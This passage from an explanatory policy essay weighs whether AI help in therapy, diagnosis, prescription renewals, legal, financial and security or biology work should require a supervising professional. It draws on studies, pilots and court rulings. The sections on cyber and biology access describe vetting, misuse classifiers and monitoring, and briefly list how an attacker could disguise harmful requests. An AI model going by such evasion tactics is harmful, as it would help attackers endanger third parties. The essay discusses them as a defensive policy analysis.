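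Some people would probably leave the list, either because they had recovered or because the coach had made it easier to put off treatment. The clinic would have to contact them to find out which. It would also have to decide whether they could keep the coach, since taking it away would give people who had recovered a reason to stay on the list. This design wouldn't help people who can't find a list to join, and in a 2022 survey, six in ten psychologists weren't accepting new patients.

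*Open access for mild symptoms only* fits the FDA advisers' greater comfort with AI for mild depression. It could reach many people, since SAMHSA estimates that 37.9 million American adults had mild anxiety symptoms in 2025, compared with 17.5 million who had moderate or severe ones. But it would exclude Karim, even though older unguided programmes helped people with his score about as much as people with milder depression.

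A fixed cut-off would also cause problems when symptoms changed. Someone might start using the coach with a PHQ-9 score of 9 and reach 15 a month later. If the software then locked them out, they would lose it just as they got worse, and they would soon learn to give milder answers. It would be better if the company brought in a coach or clinician when the score rose and let the person keep using the software. But then it would need enough staff for people with moderate and severe depression anyway, and would have less reason to turn Karim away at the start.

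## Would the rule work outside mental health?

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers also have clients who could use AI between appointments, and many people who need their help have no professional at all. Five questions help to show whether a tether would suit a particular field:

1. *Does a professional already owe this user a duty?* If not, somebody has to create the relationship first, or the tether works like a ban.
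2. *Does the risk fall on the user or on other people?* Professionals mainly look after their own clients, so a tether protects clients better than it protects strangers.
3. *Can the professional spot errors in time?* A professional can stop a mistake only if some time passes between the AI's advice and the harm.
4. *Are there enough professionals?* If there aren't, the tether shuts out many people who need help.
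5. *Is an unrestricted substitute easy to reach?* If it is, people who can't use the restricted tool will use the substitute.

Therapy-like conversation does badly on the last three because Ruth's therapist usually sees a chat only after it has affected her, therapists are scarce, and Karim has ChatGPT on his phone.

### Diagnosis that waits for a physician

A medical consultation is easier to supervise than therapy if the AI interviews the patient and a physician approves the advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this arrangement at Google. The system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not tell the patient what might be wrong or what to do. A second program checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts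 a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reviews both, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers hired actors to play patients in 60 scenarios. The actors went through each scenario three times: with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

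| Result | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Draft message sent, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality rated well after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

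These figures don't show that the AI is a better doctor. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, and these physicians had no training in withholding one or in interviewing by text. The patients were also actors following a script.

More surprisingly, the reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The reviewers were good at correcting details that the AI had invented or misremembered, and such mistakes can matter. In one case, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the supposed lack of pain there as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. But many edits just shortened the notes, and the raters may have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain. The study therefore gives little evidence that a physician's approval improves an AI's diagnosis, although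 requiring approval does leave a physician responsible for the decision.

Reviewing the AI's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, so a physician could handle ten patients in the time six used to take. However, the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because the AI's notes were so long, and some wanted easier ways to contact the patient themselves.

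The reviewing physicians had never met the patients. A service like this could therefore accept Karim without asking whether he already had a doctor, and a physician would still approve any advice before he received it. Therapy is harder to divide this way because a therapist's questions are part of the treatment. An AI that held back everything therapeutic until morning would be of little use to Ruth at 2 a.m.

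### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has allowed an AI to do more than take a medical history, and planned from the start to reduce the physician's role. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic to use AI for 12 months, with one possible extension, to renew prescriptions. The system covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. It can't renew controlled substances, injectable drugs or drugs that require routine laboratory tests. A licensed clinician must have originally prescribed the drug, but the patient doesn't need to have a professional now.

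For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Sources disagree about the second phase. Healthesystems reports that physicians will check every decision after it is made for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. In the third phase, physicians will check only random samples. Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in the first phase.

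Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests and refer the other 280 to a physician. The first physician to review the 720 renewals would agree with about 655. A second physician would review the other 65 and approve about 43, leaving about 22 that neither approved. Physicians would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious, so the AI's most common mistake was being too careful.

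These results probably overstate how well the system performs. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has started an independent review. The second physician looked only at cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. An agreement rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. The state's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly asks companies to publish that comparison, along with the results that led to each change of phase.

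The first phase is also too small to find rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong. If the first 250 patients had one renewal each, there would be a 78% chance that none of those renewals was seriously wrong. Later, a 10% sample of 10,000 renewals with ten serious errors would contain one of the errors on average, and would have a 35% chance of containing none. Physicians can safely review fewer renewals only if there are other ways to find errors, such as reports from pharmacists and hospital records.

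About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, it also said that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, and that it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

### Should a renewal require an existing doctor?

Utah has considered a similar rule for prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) asks whether Doctronic's AI should have to see the patient's medical record from another provider before renewing a prescription. Without that record, the AI can see which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since. A full record might show that someone taking an antidepressant was recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug risky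 for them.

The Office decided against a strict requirement. It argued that the list of drugs already excluded those for which a record would matter most, and that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions without one. It also noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both why.

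The argument about access is weaker than it looks, because patients without a record could also have qualified under the strict option through a free video appointment with a clinician affiliated with Doctronic. So the option would have excluded people who refused to see any clinician, but not everyone who lacked one. It was much closer to giving Karim a professional than to turning him away. The comparison with pharmacists is also imperfect, as the Office partly acknowledged. A pharmacist in Utah can supply an emergency refill for up to about a month, but an AI that keeps renewing a drug for a chronic condition could miss slow changes.

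For riskier drugs, the Office did want regular contact with a physician. It proposed that patients taking certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician review their treatment twice a year. Requiring more physician involvement for more dangerous drugs seems better than applying one rule to all 190 drugs.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for mistakes. Doctronic said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the company to drop both terms for AI renewals. The pilot agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but it protects clinicians from certain disciplinary action if their only involvement is letting Doctronic put their name on a renewal. A patient who sees a doctor's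 name there could reasonably assume that the doctor made the decision.

Many doctors objected to the pilot. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and called on the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

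Utah has nevertheless expanded its experiments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can write a *first* prescription for mild or moderate acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians check prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The app can choose only topical treatments that Nolla has approved in advance. These limits make a serious mistake less likely than with a chatbot that can say anything.

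It isn't clear that a state can authorise AI to handle prescriptions. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that states can waive only their own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to do this, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene.

The rule would be much harder to get around for prescriptions than for therapy. If Doctronic refuses to renew Karim's blood pressure drug, he can't turn to ChatGPT instead, because a pharmacist won't accept a prescription from it. Nobody controls access to advice in this way. A requirement to have a professional is therefore easier to enforce when it applies to an action that an institution has to carry out.

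### Legal advice for people without lawyers

Suppose Karim's landlord tries to evict him. A lawyer could tell him which defence to use, but US states forbid people without a law licence from doing so. In general, anyone may publish information about eviction or sell a blank form, but applying the law to Karim's case counts as practising law. These *unauthorised-practice* rules restrict people who give advice rather than those who seek it. Karim may represent himself in court and ask ChatGPT what to say.

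In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its software as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Like Tennessee's law on therapy chatbots, the order mostly restricts what companies can claim. MultiState reports that legislators are now also considering limits on AI in legal services and nursing.

A lawyer often has time to correct an AI's mistake, because a court document has no effect until somebody files it, but that time only helps if the lawyer checks the document. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and they didn't withdraw it even after the other side couldn't find the cases. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers owed their client a duty and had plenty of time to check, but they didn't protect him from the error.

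The shortage of lawyers is an even bigger problem for a tether. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. If Karim could use legal AI only through a lawyer, he would probably have to face his landlord's lawyer without a lawyer or an AI. Criminal cases are different because the state has to provide a lawyer for defendants who face jail and can't afford one. A tether there would exclude far fewer people, although many public defenders have too many clients to supervise an AI closely.

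Utah and Arizona have tried to widen access to legal services by changing who may provide them. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court created a programme that let companies apply to offer services the usual rules forbid, including advice from software or people who aren't lawyers. The companies had to report data on complaints and harm, and court staff monitored riskier services more closely. Since 2021, Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, as long as each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. It also licenses paraprofessionals to handle some kinds of cases on their own.

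Neither state requires clients to have a lawyer before they use these services, but both hold a company or licence holder responsible. Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues at Stanford studied the early results in 2022 and found little sign of serious harm to consumers, but most of the authorised companies still relied heavily on lawyers. The results are encouraging for company-level regulation but provide much less evidence about legal AI working without lawyers.

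### When a client's AI chats become evidence

A lawyer's involvement can give a client legal protection for the conversation itself, which a therapist's supervision doesn't give Ruth. *Attorney-client privilege* keeps confidential communications with a lawyer secret, and *work-product* protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on whether either applied to a defendant's conversations with Claude.

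The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was under investigation for securities fraud and had lawyers. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to analyse his legal position, and the FBI later found about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). His lawyers admitted that they hadn't told him to do this. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither kind of protection applied, even though Heppner had later given the documents to his lawyers, so prosecutors could read them.

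The judge suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed their client to use Claude. In that case, he said, Claude might arguably have worked like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*). This was a remark on a point he didn't have to decide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists it among the questions the ruling leaves open, along with whether a private AI tool would be treated differently from the public version of Claude.

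A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan had protected the ChatGPT material of someone who was suing without a lawyer. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares that case, Warner, with that of Heppner, who had lawyers but lost protection. The cases differ in other ways, and neither ruling binds other courts. But together they suggest that a lawyer needs to be involved in how the client uses the AI, and that simply having a lawyer isn't enough, just as having a therapist wasn't enough for Sophie Rottenberg.

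Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have the lawyers oversee their use. That makes sense for a company with a legal department, but it doesn't help Karim. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens access to legal help through AI. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose privilege too.

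The ruling is a good reason for someone under criminal investigation to use AI only as a lawyer directs. But a person facing eviction may have no lawyer, and a clear warning that the other side might obtain the chats would be more useful to them than a ban.

### Financial advice with and without a person

Financial companies already sell automated advice both with and without a human adviser. Customers of a robo-adviser answer questions about their goals and how much they could afford to lose, and the software then chooses and manages a mix of investments for them. A hybrid service adds a human adviser, usually for a higher fee. In the United States, a company that runs either kind of service generally has to register as an investment adviser and act in its customers' best interests. This duty applies even if customers never speak to the company's staff, so they can have legal protection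 without a personal adviser.

Software on its own can help some investors. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied an automated tool at an Indian brokerage. Investors who held very few stocks diversified after they started using the tool, which reduced their risk. Those already well diversified gained much less and traded more, which added to their costs.

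Human advisers seem to matter partly because they keep customers from leaving. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied a large American hybrid service that assigned customers to advisers roughly at random, and found that advisers affected whether customers stayed. Similarly, supporters in the guided treatment programmes had a larger effect on whether people finished than on how they felt. Staying can be valuable, because someone who panics and sells everything during a crash may miss the recovery. But every customer in the study had an adviser, so it can't show how the same people would have done with software alone.

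Human advisers also cost too much for people with small savings. Suppose adding a human adviser raises the annual fee by 0.3% of the customer's money. Someone with $500,000 would pay an extra $1,500 a year, which could buy several meetings, but someone with $20,000 would pay an extra $60, which might cover less than half an hour. If financial AI required a human adviser, companies would have little reason to serve the customer with $20,000.

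The adviser may also make the advice worse. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent people posing as customers to financial advisers in the Boston area and reported in 2012 that the advisers often encouraged them to chase past returns and buy high-fee funds. A therapist usually has no financial reason to want Ruth to follow the coach's bad advice, but an adviser on commission might.

Britain has a similar rule for one kind of financial decision. Since 2015, people who want to give up a guaranteed workplace pension worth more than £30,000 have had to get professional advice first. The pension scheme has to check that they did, so they can't avoid the rule by asking a chatbot instead. The decision suits such a rule because it is usually irreversible and an adviser can assess it beforehand.

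The rule still failed many steelworkers who transferred out of the British Steel pension scheme. The UK regulator found that nearly half of the advice it reviewed was unsuitable. The steelworkers had a professional with a legal duty to them, enough time to catch a mistake and no way to skip the required advice. But many advisers earned their fee only if the transfer went ahead, which gave them a reason to recommend it even when it was unsuitable. The regulator largely banned this practice in 2020. A regulator that makes people see a professional therefore needs to check how the professional gets paid.

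### When the user is the professional

In computer security and biology, the person who wants to use the AI is often the professional. A security engineer may ask an AI to find a flaw in a hospital's software and show how an attacker could exploit it. A criminal might ask for the same thing. If the AI helps the criminal, the victims are the hospital's patients, who never used the AI.

Developers therefore vet the users. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that OpenAI started in February 2026 for people who defend computer systems. The company strengthened safeguards for everyone and gave approved users a way to get more help. In April it named the first organisations to take part, including open-source security teams and large companies. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI says that access should grow with "trust,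 validation, and safeguards".

In a later version of the scheme, called Daybreak, OpenAI asks organisations about their security work, what they want to do with the model and which workspace they will use it in. Individuals can also apply if they are at least 18. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security more widely, and doesn't approve everyone.

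The rules also limit what approved organisations can do with their access. Under an earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, they had to reserve the workspace for approved staff doing internal security work, and could not use it to run products for customers. Otherwise a vetted company could build the model into an app and make its abilities available to unvetted people. OpenAI also automatically monitors for signs of misuse after approval.

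AI companies have similar arrangements in biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it offered a less restricted version to selected customers in fields such as biodefence. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 that year. Programs called classifiers check conversations as they happen and block help with biological weapons, but Anthropic can exempt vetted customers whose legitimate research would otherwise trigger them. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need to discuss how a virus spreads in detail that would be alarming if the request came from someone unknown to the company.

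Vetting can let in attackers and turn away honest people. Suppose 20,000 people apply for access to a company's security model, and 20 of them want to attack someone. If the company rejects 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 10% of the others, it will let in two attackers and turn away about 2,000 honest people. Some of those 2,000 might have fixed dangerous flaws. But two attackers with a powerful model could do more harm than the company prevented by rejecting the other 18, so it needs to keep monitoring people after approving them.

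### What a therapist can't do about an attacker

A therapist can supervise Ruth's use of a coach because they both want her to get better. She may hide things out of shame, but she has reasons to tell him if the coach frightens her or makes her worse. Someone planning a cyberattack wants the AI to help with something a supervisor would want to stop, so he will mislead even a kind professional who asks how things are going. He can describe the work as a school project, split it into harmless-looking questions, or use the supervised tool for innocent tasks and another one for the attack.

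The professional may not know enough to catch him either. Ruth's therapist can recognise mania in a transcript but probably can't tell whether code repairs a hospital's network or breaks into it. Therapists must also keep what clients tell them confidential, with exceptions for serious threats, so they are a poor choice for routine security monitoring.

Having a therapist or a respectable employer is little guarantee that a person will not cause harm. The American microbiologist Bruce Ivins would have passed almost any test based only on those two things. He had been seeing mental health professionals, and he worked at a US Army laboratory and had permission to handle anthrax. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died in 2008 before he could stand trial, and some scientists have questioned the evidence. In 2011, a panel of behavioural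 experts concluded that his psychiatric history should have prevented him from getting his security clearance, but that the people responsible for it hadn't obtained or acted on the information.

Still, unlike a therapist, an institution can confirm that a project exists, restrict which staff work on it, keep records of what they do and investigate anything strange. It has a reason to do so, because the developer can cut off everyone there if one employee misuses the model. In biology, a safety committee may have to approve a risky experiment before it starts, and many companies that make synthetic DNA check both the order and the customer. Like a pharmacist, a DNA supplier can stop someone who got dangerous advice elsewhere from acting on it.

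Relying on institutions has drawbacks too. Much of the software the world depends on comes from volunteers who have no employer to vouch for them, and a researcher at a small university in a poor country may find it harder to prove her credentials than someone at a famous one. OpenAI's decision to let individuals apply reduces this problem but gives up some of the protection an institution provides. Vetting also does less good once anyone can download a model with similar abilities, because no developer can monitor a copy running on someone else's computer.

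The table applies the five tests to each field and gives the restriction that seems to fit best.

| Use of AI | Does a professional already owe the user a duty? | Who is at risk? | Can the professional spot errors in time? | Are there enough professionals? | Is there an easy substitute? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | For people in treatment | Mainly the user | Slow changes, but rarely a bad reply | No | Yes | Supervision that comes with the tool |
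| Medical diagnosis | For people with a doctor | Mainly the user | Yes, if advice waits for approval | Not everywhere | Yes for advice; no for tests and drugs | Approval by any qualified physician |
| Prescription renewal | Often, but the prescriber may be long gone | Mainly the user | Before the pharmacy fills it; later checks may be too late | Not everywhere | No | Review that depends on the drug's risk |
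| Civil legal problems | Rarely, for people on low incomes | Mainly the user | Before filing, if the lawyer checks | No | Yes | Responsible companies and clear warnings |
| Criminal defence | Usually, once there is a case | Mainly the user | Usually | In law, but many are overloaded | Yes, but prosecutors may get the chats | AI use that the lawyer directs |
| Everyday investing | The company does, if it is a registered adviser | Mainly the user | Sometimes | Not for small savers | Yes | A legal duty on the company |
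| Giving up a guaranteed pension | Once the user hires an adviser | The user and their family | Yes | Mostly, at a price | No | Advice from someone with no stake in the answer |
| Advanced biology and computer security | Usually not; the user is the professional | Other people | Rarely, if the user hides the purpose | Not the main problem | Increasingly | Vetted users, responsible institutions and monitoring |
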